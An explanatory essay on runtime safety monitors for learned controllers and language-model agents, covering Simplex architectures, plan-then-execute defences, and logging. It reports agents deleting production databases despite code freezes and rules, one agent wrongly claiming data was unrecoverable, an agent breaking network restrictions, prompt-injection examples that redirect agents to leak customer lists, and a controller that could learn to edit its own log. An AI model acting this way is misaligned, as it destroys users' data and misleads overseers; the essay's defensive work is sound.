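The filter passes on a request to accelerate at 2 m/s² unchanged at 45 m, but turns it into moderate braking at 30 m. A Simplex monitor would leave the request unchanged until the car was close to 22.5 m, and then brake as hard as possible. The filter intervenes earlier but makes smaller changes, and its smoother commands cause less wear and are more comfortable for passengers.

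The optimisation may have no solution if the limits conflict, so designers have to show that a safe command always exists or prepare a fallback for when none does. A filter also restricts only the range of actions, so engineers would need to combine it with a fixed plan in phases where the exact sequence matters.

| | Classical Simplex | Black-Box Simplex | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers must establish first | The fallback keeps the system in its safe set | The monitor accepts only safe plans, and the system starts with one | A safe command always exists within the limits |
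| Response to an unsafe command | The fallback takes over | The system continues the last accepted plan | The filter passes on the closest safe command |
| Main difficulty | Finding a fallback they can prove safe | Finishing the checks in time | Solving the optimisation reliably |

### Tests on robots

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) simulated a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path, with a slow, conventional steering method as the fallback. To find the fallback's safe set, they ran about 1.19 million simulations from different starting positions and angles. Within the set they chose, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path under the fallback. They then reduced this limit by 0.05 m, the farthest the robot could move in one control period, so that the switch to the fallback would come in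 time.

They tested two learned controllers, one fully trained and one whose training they had stopped early to make it unsafe. Each controller drove a square track 30 times. The largest deviations were:

| Learned controller | Alone | With Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Training stopped early | 2.753 m | 0.936 m |
| Fully trained | 1.375 m | 0.708 m |

Simplex kept both within 1 m, though both exceeded the 0.681 m the analysis had predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute the larger error to the track's sharp turns, which created situations their analysis had not covered. As on the wet road, the model of the fallback was too optimistic, but here the robot had enough spare distance to absorb the error. Thirty runs without a violation are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

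Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used real machines in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They ran the neural network and the safety functions on one chip but isolated them from each other, so that an attack on the network's operating system would not disable the monitor. Their first machine was a pendulum that had to balance upright. The monitor calculated an index of instability, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the fallback's estimated safe set. The fallback took over when the index passed 1 and, to prevent rapid switching, returned control to the network only when the index dropped below 0.1.

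To save computing time, Nesti and colleagues checked only the current state, not the predicted next one. This caused no failures in their experiments, probably because their estimate of the safe set was cautious. But a single bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacted, so the proof no longer fully applies. The slowest of 10,000 control cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

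The second machine was a rover that drove through corridors. The monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, they imitated an attack by doubling the speeds that the network requested. The monitor limited the commands, and the rover completed the course. These demonstrations do not establish how often the system would fail.

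### Giving the controller limited authority

Engineers can also let the learned controller adjust the fixed plan by a small amount. In the earlier example with a = 1, where random disturbances of size 1 act for 25 steps and the correction capacity is 15, the fixed plan fails 0.27% of the time. Engineers could let a learned controller add a correction of at most 0.1 per step to this plan.

If the controller pushes in the same wrong direction at every step, the plan's risk rises to 0.64%. If it always pushes away from the plan, whichever side the system is on, the risk is about 1%. But if the forecast missed a steady push of 0.4 per step, a correction of 0.1 against that push cuts the risk from 16% to 6.7%. Giving the controller a little authority can therefore be useful while limiting the harm from a bad controller, provided the limit takes into account the length of the phase.

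The Space Launch System has a similar arrangement called *adaptive augmenting control*, which does not use a neural network. Engineers design an ordinary control law with gains set in advance, much like the Saturn V's. The adaptive part can change only one number, which multiplies the overall gain. It raises this multiplier when the rocket's pointing error is larger than a simple model predicts. It lowers the multiplier when it detects rapid oscillations in the steering commands, which suggest that the controller is shaking the structure. When neither problem is present, the multiplier returns towards 1.

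NASA's published design keeps the multiplier between about 0.5 and 2. With the Saturn V's early gain of 0.9, that would allow gains from 0.45 to 1.8. If the rocket is stable at every allowed gain, the adaptive part cannot make it unstable by settling on a bad value. Rapid changes within the range need a separate check.

This is much safer than the arrangement on the X-15-3, whose adaptive system set the main gain itself and could raise it beyond the stable range. The Space Launch System's fixed control law is designed to fly the rocket without any adaptation. A normal ascent such as Artemis I's mainly tests whether the adaptive part avoids disturbing a healthy rocket, and provides little evidence about how well the multiplier would keep a rocket with a serious fault under control.

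### When the monitor intervenes too often

The main objection to these designs is that a cautious monitor takes control away from the learned controller when nothing is wrong. The learned controller may then contribute too little to be worth having. Jäger and colleagues' results on the square track seem to support this. The fully trained controller averaged 0.730 m/s alone but only 0.492 m/s with Simplex, barely faster than the fallback alone at 0.490 m/s.

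Much of the slowdown probably came from the rule for switching back. After each switch, the fallback stayed in control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed to settle in the simulations. At its top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot would cover about 6 m in that time, and the sides of the track were only 7.5 to 10 m long. After one switch at a corner, the fallback could therefore be driving for most of the next side. On a gently curving track, the monitor rarely, if ever, needed to intervene, and Simplex reduced the speed only from 0.544 to 0.543 m/s.

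Some of the speed lost on the square track was worth giving up, because the learned controller strayed 1.375 m from the path when it drove alone and may have gained some of its speed by breaking the safety limit. A bigger problem for Simplex is that an existing conventional controller averaged 0.949 m/s on the same track and never strayed more than 0.734 m. Engineers should look for a better conventional controller before they build a safety system around a learned one.

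Frequent interventions can also make a system less safe if people respond by turning it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable Auto GCAS. Its designers therefore measured how late a recovery could begin. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Starting this late reduces false alarms but leaves little room for error, so the system needs an accurate model of the recovery.

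*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) offers two other remedies, applied to self-driving cars. When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety system first reports which limit the action would break and requests another proposal. The fallback takes over only if the new proposal also fails. Neural Simplex, an earlier variant that retrains the learned controller, also passes some information from the safe side to reduce needless switches.

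Their second remedy lets the safety system use some of the learned system's output, which safety standards normally prohibit. An earlier design braked for any obstacle the learned system had missed, even one in another lane. The new design uses learned lane detection to select the safety system's response. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores irrelevant ones.

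Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles, provided that lane detection works and that neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. But if both fail at once, the car is less safe than with the earlier design. Suppose a lane fault alone leads to an unsafe action 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 80% of the time without a safety system, and a lane fault misleads the new safety system half the time. When both faults are present, the chance of an unsafe action is 20% with the earlier design, 52% with the new one and 84% with no safety system. Bansal and colleagues consider double faults to be outside the guarantee of either design, but in practice a dirty or faulty sensor could cause both faults. The guarantee also holds only if obstacles do not move, which excludes much of ordinary driving.

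Restricting the learned controller only during a high-risk phase avoids much of this problem. On the square track, Simplex made the fully trained robot about a third slower. If a fixed plan caused the same slowdown during a phase that normally takes 5% of a task, the whole task would take about 2.4% longer. The monitor would still need to watch for dangerous states outside the phase, but engineers could set looser limits there if mistakes were easier to correct.

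## Holding a software agent to the plan

An agent built on a language model acts by calling other programs. The model writes text that names a tool, such as a database query or an email sender. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for its next call. Researchers call this closed loop *ReAct*, short for "reason and act". No call takes effect until the surrounding program runs it, so that program can do the job of the switch in a Simplex system.

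### Planning before reading

In *plan-then-execute*, the model writes its whole list of steps before it reads any outside material. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) divides the work among three components. A planner, usually a strong language model, turns the request into a list of steps. A verifier, which can be a person, a second model or a rule-based program, checks the list. An executor carries out the steps in order. It can be a smaller model, or a few lines of ordinary code that read the next step and run it.

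Suppose someone asks an agent to email last month's sales total to the finance director. The plan might have three steps: read the sales report, add up the sales, and send the total to the director's address in the company directory. A ReAct agent would choose each step only after seeing the result of the previous one.

The difference matters if an attacker has hidden an instruction in the sales report, such as one to send the customer list to an outside address. This attack is called *prompt injection*. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a ReAct loop, the hidden instruction is part of the input that determines the next call. Under plan-then-execute, the list of calls is complete before the executor opens the report, so the hidden instruction cannot add a call. Del Rosario and colleagues call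 this *control-flow integrity*, a software security term for preventing an attacker from changing which operations a program runs.

The plan does not protect the data that passes between steps. In an example from the same guide, an agent searches the web for a company report, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the web page can plant a malicious link in the report. The agent then follows its plan exactly and delivers the link to the chief executive.

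A loosely written plan leaves even more undecided. If the last step reads "send the total to the address given in the report", whoever edits the report chooses the recipient. The plan should therefore fix the recipient as well as the tool. Where it cannot fix a value, it can restrict the value's form. For example, a sales total that must be a number between 0 and 10 million cannot contain a sentence, though the number can still be wrong. Del Rosario and colleagues also suggest having a separate model with no tools read the untrusted material and return only structured data.

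The executor needs limits too, because in many systems it is a ReAct agent that works out how to do each step. If it can use every tool at every step, hostile text can redirect it without changing the plan. The guide recommends giving it only the tools for the current step, so that an agent adding up figures has a calculator but can't send email.

The guide also recommends a loop that writes a new plan when a step fails, which makes an agent more likely to finish. This conflicts with its recommended protection against injection, which would be lost because the planner would be working from material the agent has read since it started, including any hostile text. During a high-risk phase, the executor should either stop when no prepared branch fits or send the new plan back through the verifier.

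The main human check in the guide is also a review of the whole plan before execution. A person who approves a flawed plan one step at a time may miss the flaw because no single step looks wrong. Reviewers can still miss an error in a plausible plan. The guide gives arguments for the security benefit but no measurements of it.

### Whether agents follow the plans they write

Many developers put a plan in the agent's instructions and assume the agent will follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. None of these is among the strongest models of 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger ones.

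The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks in a simulated home, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web has 1,341 tasks on websites, and the researchers used 204 more from WebArena. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software bugs to repair. The researchers ran everything with three random seeds and allowed at most 24 actions per task.

They compared three conditions. In the first, the agent ran a plain ReAct loop. In the second, the model chose a type of plan and wrote one, and an ordinary ReAct agent received the plan as text. In the third, the model again chose a type of plan, but a program passed the task to an executor built to enforce that type. There were four types:

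- *Predefined*: the model writes all the steps at the start, and the executor never revises them.
- *Sequential*: the executor does one step at a time and may revise the rest after each.
- *Hierarchical*: the model splits the task into smaller goals and hands them to separate workers.
- *Search*: the model writes up to four competing plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best result.

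A rule-based checker then compared each plan in the second condition with the agent's actions. It counted a plan as kept if every checkable step appeared in the planned order, even with extra actions in between. In their summary, Oota and colleagues say that agents kept the plan in 22 to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, but their detailed results include a rate of 12% for Gemma on SWE-bench. For WebArena, the results table shows 42 to 68%, while the paper's text gives a narrower range.

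Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. On ALFWorld, they fully followed 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with about an 80% chance of following each step, which would mean following all of a ten-step plan about 11% of the time. The other two models' rates fell faster as plans got longer.

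These percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, and after correcting for chance, the checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Departing from a plan also isn't always a mistake, since an agent that finds the mug on the way to the cupboard has no reason to open the cupboard. But if the plan is meant to prevent an irreversible action, a reviewer who approved it needs to know that the agent will follow it, and text alone did not ensure that.

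### What enforcement gained and what fixing the plan cost

The paper's main result is that enforcement raised DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. The higher figure comes from the search executor, which tried about three plans per task and reset the simulated home before each. An engineer cannot reset a live database after every failed attempt, so this result is weak evidence of how well enforcement would work in high-risk phases.

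Extra attempts explain only part of the gain. When the researchers gave plain ReAct three attempts and the same judge, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 0.44 to 0.53. The variety of the search executor's plans evidently helped too, but that benefit comes from exploring, which a fixed plan rules out.

The predefined mode corresponds to a fixed plan. The researchers ran every mode on every task, regardless of which mode the model would have chosen, so the results show how much fixing the plan reduces performance. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

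| Benchmark | Model | Plan given as text | Predefined, never revised | Sequential, may revise | Best of the four modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 91.8 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 79.6 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 (search) |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 (search) |
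| Mind2Web | Gemma | 4.3 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 14.7 (predefined) |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 58.0 (search) |
| WebArena | Qwen | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 57.7 (search) |
| WebArena | Gemma | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 (hierarchical) |

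The predefined executor did better than a plan given as text in nine of the twelve cases, tied in one, and did worse in two. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the agents in the text condition chose their own type of plan and often picked the sequential one.

On ALFWorld, agents that could not revise their plan (the predefined column) scored 4 to 11 percentage points lower than agents that could (the sequential column). Averaged over all twelve cases, the loss was only about one point, and for Qwen and Gemma on SWE-bench the predefined plan did better. This may be partly because revising a plan gives a weaker model more chances to make it worse.

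Fixed plans hurt performance most in ALFWorld, probably because the agent doesn't know where things are when it writes the plan. A step such as "take the mug from the countertop" fails if the mug is in the sink. Before a database migration, by contrast, engineers can look up every table and count every record. A fixed plan should hurt performance less when the planner knows more in advance.

Fixed plans also often stopped partway. Within the limit of 24 actions, the predefined executor finished every step on 54 to 73% of ALFWorld tasks, 3 to 9% of Mind2Web tasks and about 1% of SWE-bench tasks. A benchmark task sometimes succeeds even when the plan is unfinished, and a failure only lowers the score. But an unfinished plan in a live system can leave data split between two places, so a plan for a high-risk phase needs a safe stopping point after every step.

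A language model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing their outcomes, and the scores had almost no relation to success. DeepSeek's plans in the text condition averaged 2.84, yet the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. Most plans scored near the top, which makes any relation harder to detect, but a verifier that only reads a plan can't replace a rehearsal.

The models were also poor at choosing a type of plan, doing no better than if their choices had been shuffled at random among the tasks. Developers, rather than the agent, should therefore decide in advance which phases call for a fixed plan.

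None of the benchmarks measured damage. A failed ALFWorld task counts the same whether the agent gave up or broke something, so the study can show how much a fixed plan reduces task completion but not how much harm it prevents. The main evidence on harm prevention so far comes from accidents.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts and writes software. By his account, he declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. He said the agent then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable. He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from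 live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. The freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent still had the ability to delete the database.

Lemkin also reported that the agent told him the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

The second deletion took place on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a mismatch in its login details during a routine task in a test environment. It then deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and with it the live database. Crane says this took nine seconds and that his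 project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked.

Railway confirms the central facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's system accepted the request because the token was valid. Users could undo deletions made through the company's website for 48 hours, but deletions made through the older route the agent used took effect immediately.

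Crane says he created the token to manage web domains, that nothing warned him it could delete data, and that Railway offered no way to limit it. Abdelwahab replies that Railway had tokens limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Neither limit restricts a token to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, so Crane's complaint is at least partly fair.

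They also differ about the backups. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, when he believed his newest usable backup was three months old, but Railway had separate off-site copies. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". So PocketOS and its customers lost at least a working day and many hours of manual work, but apparently not the data.

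In the third case, the agent had permission to delete things. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, described it in March 2026. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and lists everything it manages in a *state file*. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform began creating duplicates of his existing systems. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates.

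He then supplied an archive from the old computer, which contained the original state file. The agent restored that file and used Terraform to destroy everything it listed. The file accurately described the live course platform, so it was the wrong list to use for removing duplicates. Terraform deleted the platform, its database and the automatic snapshots, along with about two and a half years of coursework. Amazon's support staff recovered the data about a day later. This is Grigorev's own account, and he accepts much of the blame for letting the agent run such commands without reviewing them.

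To protect him, a fixed plan would have had to include what he expected Terraform to remove. "Destroy everything in the state file" is a short, clear plan, but an agent that followed it strictly would still have deleted the live database. Terraform can list what it is about to remove before it removes anything. If the plan had said that the list should contain only the duplicates created that day, the agent would have had a reason to stop when the live database appeared on it.

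### What an agent's explanation is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The reply listed the rules the agent had broken and stated that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane presented the reply as a written confession, as did much of the press coverage.

The model generated the reply by the same process as any other answer. Crane had asked it to account for the deletion, and an apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation of such a conversation. The model could draw on the earlier text of the session, but it had no record of the computation that produced the command. It might have written much the same confession if the real cause had been something else, such as a misleading error message. A fluent, specific answer can still be wrong, as was the agent's claim in Lemkin's case that the data could not be restored.

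An explanation can still suggest what to look for. If the agent writes that it assumed the volume belonged to the test environment, an engineer can search the session records to see what the agent had read about that volume and whether it ran any command to check. The explanation is only a hypothesis about the cause, which those records may support or contradict.

The causes that matter most for prevention are that the token was on the machine, it had wide permissions, and the deletion took effect immediately. These don't depend on what happened inside the model, so Railway could confirm all three without asking the agent.

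### Removing credentials and tools for the phase

Before a high-risk phase begins, operators should remove the credentials and tools that could do irreversible harm, rather than rely on telling the agent not to use them. Without the necessary permission, a destructive call fails even if the model proposes it. An instruction only changes how likely the model is to propose the call, so it does not change the agent's authority, in the sense used for physical controllers.

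If an agent would propose a destructive call in 1 task out of 1,000, and an instruction prevents 95% of those calls, a company that runs 100,000 tasks a year would still see five destructive calls a year. A better model or a clearer instruction would lower that number, but no number of clean runs could show that it was zero.

PocketOS was using one of the strongest models available at the time, and the problem has persisted in later models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent had broken its network restrictions during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

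Deleting the agent's own password is not enough, because other credentials may be within its reach. Engineers can take these steps before a phase:

1. List every credential on the machines and accounts the agent can use, including those that people left in files for other jobs.
2. Disable each dangerous one at the service that accepts it, so that forgotten copies stop working too.
3. Run the agent in an isolated environment that contains none of the others.
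4. Give the executor a new credential that permits only the calls in the plan and expires a little after the phase's maximum duration.
5. Restore the agent's normal access only after the checks that end the phase.

In the fourth step, the limit on the phase should stop the executor before the credential expires, because a credential that expires while the executor is moving data interrupts the work.

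Some protection belongs in the service. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its programming interface, as it already did for those requested on its website. An otherwise irreversible deletion can therefore be corrected if someone notices in time. Tool makers can also leave the dangerous command out, so that the agent needs no instruction against using it. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that version 8 of Prisma, his company's database software, has no reset command, though this is a vendor's description of its own product.

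If something goes wrong during the phase, an agent without credentials can still read error messages and suggest a repair, but an engineer has to be available to carry it out. A 40-minute migration once a week would take less than 2% of that engineer's 40-hour working week. A system under continuous change would take much more of it, and engineers might do better to make each change reversible and shorten the phase.

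Dangerous permissions are also hard to withhold when the task requires them. Grigorev wanted the agent to delete something, so he could not forbid all deletion. He could have given it a credential that covered only the new resources. He could also have turned on the cloud provider's deletion protection for the live database, which he did afterwards.

### A database migration, step by step

Suppose a company stores customers' phone numbers in its main customer table and wants to move them to a new table, so that each customer can have several. The main table has 240,000 customers, and 198,500 of them have a phone number. The company uses a language-model agent for most of its database work.

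The agent drafts the plan a few days earlier from a description of the tables. An engineer reviews it and rehearses it on a copy of the database, which takes 40 minutes. The engineer also creates the new, empty table in advance, so that the migration needs no permission to create or delete tables. Just before the phase, the company pauses changes to customer records and takes a *snapshot*, a complete copy of the database at that moment, to serve as the restore point.

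An ordinary program carries out the plan, and the agent has no access to the live database while it runs. The program can make only five kinds of call:

| Step | Permitted call | Expected result | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count customers and phone numbers | 240,000 and 198,500 | Stop, because the plan was written for different data |
| 2 | Count the same records in a test restoration of the snapshot | The same two numbers | Stop, because there is no proven restore point |
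| 3 | Copy the phone numbers of the next 10,000 customers, 24 times | As many new rows as that group has phone numbers | Undo the group and stop |
| 4 | Compare every phone number in the two tables | 198,500 matches and no differences | Stop, and leave the application on the old table |
| 5 | Switch the application to the new table and look up 100 test customers | The same 100 answers as before | Switch back and stop |

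The program's credential lets it read the customer table, add rows to the new one and change the setting that determines which table the application uses. The program cannot delete or alter a customer record. The snapshot is in a separate account that neither the program nor the agent can reach. If the migration is still running after 80 minutes, twice the rehearsed time, the program finishes or undoes the current group and calls the engineer.

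Each group of 10,000 customers is a single *transaction*, a set of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. Suppose the seventh group has 8,214 phone numbers and the connection drops during the copy. The program reconnects and counts the rows from that group. If it finds none, it repeats the copy once. If it finds 8,214, the copy succeeded and the program moves on. Any other number should be impossible and would mean that the plan is based on a wrong assumption about the database, so the program stops.

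Step 4 compares the full table because counts can miss errors. If the copy swaps two customers' numbers, the total is still 198,500. If 100 of the 198,500 numbers are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 misses all of them about 60% of the time. A computer can compare the whole table quickly, so there is little reason to sample.

The plan leaves out deleting the old phone numbers, the one step that would be hard to reverse. Until the company deletes them, it can go back by pointing the application at the old table again. It keeps writing new phone numbers to both tables for a week, then treats the deletion as a separate high-risk phase with its own approval and snapshot. Restoring the first snapshot is the last resort during the migration, and it works well only because the company paused changes. If customers had been making 30 changes a minute, restoring after 40 minutes would have lost 1,200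 changes.

Agents can also follow this pattern of checking before and after each action on jobs that no ordinary program could do. Michelson, Bibal and Minton (*Agents on a LEASH*, 2026) built an agent that screens papers submitted to an academic journal. Before each small action, such as typing a username, the agent checks that the right box is on the page, and afterwards it checks that the box contains the right text. If a check fails, the agent exits and waits for its next run. Nine of its first 91 decisions on the journal's live site were wrong, and people confirmed each decision before acting on it.

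Some of those errors show again that an agent can disregard an instruction. The prompt told the agent to check only whether authors had answered three questions, and not to judge the answers. It judged some of them anyway and marked complete submissions as incomplete.

For comparison, Michelson and colleagues gave the whole task in one prompt to Comet, a commercial browser agent, on a private copy of the site with five test papers. They had been unwilling to try it on the real site, where its login would have allowed it to reject a paper. Comet got every paper right in one run and 60% right in another. In a third run, it never finished and requested six web addresses that did not exist. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

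LEASH uses a language model for both the checks and the actions, so one misreading of a page could affect both. The migration avoids this because the counts come from the database. After the comparison in step 4 and the lookups in step 5 pass, the engineer confirms the result, the program's credential expires and the agent gets its normal access back. The program has saved the expected and actual count for every group, so the agent and the engineer can see what changed while the agent was locked out.

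## Recording deviations and correcting them afterwards

After the migration, the agent can resume work because the program saved an expected and an actual count for every group. People or programs can use a deviation log like this to repair the current task, and engineers can use it to improve the next one by correcting the plan or retraining the learned controller. Repairing the task mainly requires an accurate picture of the current state, while improving the next one also requires a record of what the system measured, what it commanded and what else it might have done. A log without that record can be almost useless for learning even if it is good enough for repair.

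### Correcting the drift on Apollo 10

NASA's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Flight Evaluation Report* for Apollo 10, which flew in May 1969, compares the flight with the plan at each major event. The rocket had drifted from the plan by the time the first stage shut down, and the upper stages then had about nine minutes to correct the drift.

| | Deviation at first-stage cutoff | Error left at orbit insertion |
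|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.43 s late | 0.28 s late |
| Altitude | 0.51 km low | 0.14 km low |
| Speed | 10.81 m/s fast | 0.07 m/s slow |
| Angle of the flight path | 0.599° low | 0.0059° low |

The remaining errors in altitude and speed are smaller than the measurement uncertainty, which NASA puts at 250 metres for each component of position and 0.7 m/s for each component of velocity. The true speed error may therefore have been several times larger than 0.07 m/s, though still tiny compared with the rocket's speed of 7,793 m/s.

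The deviations did not shrink steadily. At second-stage cutoff the rocket was 13.22 m/s slow, a larger speed error than at the end of the first stage. The guidance was aiming for orbit rather than the original path, so the larger error was not a failure, and only the final errors measure how well the guidance did.

The size of a deviation, and even its sign, can depend on whether engineers compare the flight with the plan at the same time or at the same event. The centre engine shut down within 0.1 seconds of its planned time, when the rocket was 28.49 m/s slower than planned. The outer engines then burned 1.43 seconds longer than planned, at almost 4 g, which added roughly 50 m/s. The rocket was about 40 m/s too slow at the planned cutoff time, but 10.81 m/s too fast at the actual cutoff. Both figures are correct, so a log should record which comparison it uses.

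More than half of the delay arose because the planned trajectory used an outdated thrust forecast. Shortly before launch, engineers had lowered their forecast by about 40,000 newtons per engine, or 0.6%. Measured against the newer forecast, the cutoff was only 0.63 seconds late. If the log had not recorded which forecast the plan used, an engineer might have looked for a fault in the engines.

### Apollo 6

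Apollo 6, an uncrewed test flight in April 1968, was much harder to correct, although its first stage caused little trouble. George C. Marshall Space Flight Center's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Flight Evaluation Report* (1968) says the sideways velocity was 21.94 m/s off plan when that stage cut off, which posed no problem for the later guidance.

At 412.9 seconds, one of the five second-stage engines failed. Someone had swapped the control wires for two engines' oxygen valves, so shutting down the failed engine closed the valve of a healthy one, which stopped 1.3 seconds later.

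The designers had prepared the flight program for the loss of only one engine. With three engines left, the program replaced the measured acceleration with a stored value for four and extended its estimate of the remaining burn from 101 to 126 seconds, which was still about 45 seconds too short. The program normally froze the steering commands 5 seconds before the stage shut down. Because the estimate was too short, it froze them for about 59 seconds, and the rocket climbed too high.

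About 28 seconds into the third stage's guided flight, the rocket was 172.1 m/s too slow and 9.1 km too high. The computer pitched the nose down to lose altitude, but this left the rocket descending too fast, so the computer pitched the nose up again. A limit of one degree per second restricted the steering for about two-thirds of this stage's guided flight. When the engine stopped, the nose pointed about 49 degrees above the horizontal and the rocket was 48.9 m/s too fast. The highest point of the orbit was 360 km instead of 189 km.

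The George C. Marshall Space Flight Center judged the orbit acceptable, and a later simulation indicated that the mission could have continued from it. But the third-stage engine failed to restart, probably because of a fuel leak.

On Apollo 6, closed-loop guidance was in charge throughout, but it could respond freely for only 62 of the roughly 333 seconds between the engine failures and the third-stage cutoff. For the rest, it was using stored accelerations, frozen, or limited by the maximum turning rate. An accurate record of position and velocity was not enough, because the program assumed the wrong number of working engines. The measured acceleration could have exposed the error, but the program was not using it at the time. Before a controller starts a correction, it should therefore check its assumptions about the machine as well as the machine's position.

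### What to record

A log that can support both repair and learning needs these entries:

| Entry | Physical controller | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Version and current row | Version and current step |
| Expected state | Position and velocity at this point | Number of records after this step |
| Measured state | Raw reading, estimate and uncertainty | Count from the database, and the query that produced it |
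| Command sent | Steering angle, and the angle the actuator reached | Exact call, and the service's reply |
| Command the learned controller would have sent | Proposed angle, inputs and version of the weights | Proposed call, inputs and version of the model |
| Mode change | Time, new mode and the reading that triggered it | Time, new permissions, and the check or person that triggered the change |
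| Gap in the data | Start, end and cause | Start, end and cause |

Engineers should keep the raw readings because processing can remove the event they later need to find. During start-up, the thrust of the Saturn V's first-stage engines swung by about 445,000 newtons, 80 times a second. This oscillation was normal, but NASA notes that filtering the data often removed it.

Precise times matter for working out what caused what. On Apollo 6, some of the computer's error records showed only that two redundant circuits had disagreed sometime in the previous 30 seconds. Two engines failed 1.3 seconds apart, so records that coarse could not have shown which failed first.

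Labels need checking too. The documentation for Apollo 6's flight program said that one bit indicated a failure of the centre engine, but the program set that bit when an outer engine failed. As a result, the live data pointed to the wrong engine, although the mistake did not affect the flight.

The log should show a missing value as a gap. If a sensor loses contact for three seconds and the program repeats the last reading, the system will look steady in the log while nobody was measuring it. For Apollo 10, NASA used three separate tables to list the measurements that engineers had waived before launch, those that malfunctioned and those that were questionable. A reader could tell an instrument that had failed from one that nobody had expected to work.

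In software, the program should log each call before sending it and add the reply afterwards. If the program crashes in between, the log will contain a call without a reply, and the engineer will know to check whether that call took effect. If the program logged calls only after they succeeded, there would be no record that the last call was sent.

Most of this data takes little space to store. Fifty numbers of 8 bytes each, recorded 100 times a second for ten minutes, take up 24 megabytes. The inputs to a language model can be longer and may include customers' personal data, so operators also have to limit who can read them.

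### Who may write to the log

Each component should record the data it handles directly. The sensors' software writes the measurements, the monitor writes the mode changes, and the program that carries out the plan writes the commands. The learned controller can submit its proposed commands to a separate recording program, which timestamps and saves them. Nothing should be able to change or delete an entry once it is in the log. A correction should be a new entry that refers to the old one.

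The learned controller should not be able to edit the log, because other components use the log to decide whether to give the controller authority again. If it could, even an accidental edit could remove the evidence of an earlier mistake. And if developers rewarded it during retraining for keeping recorded deviations small, it could learn to change the record instead of reducing the deviations.

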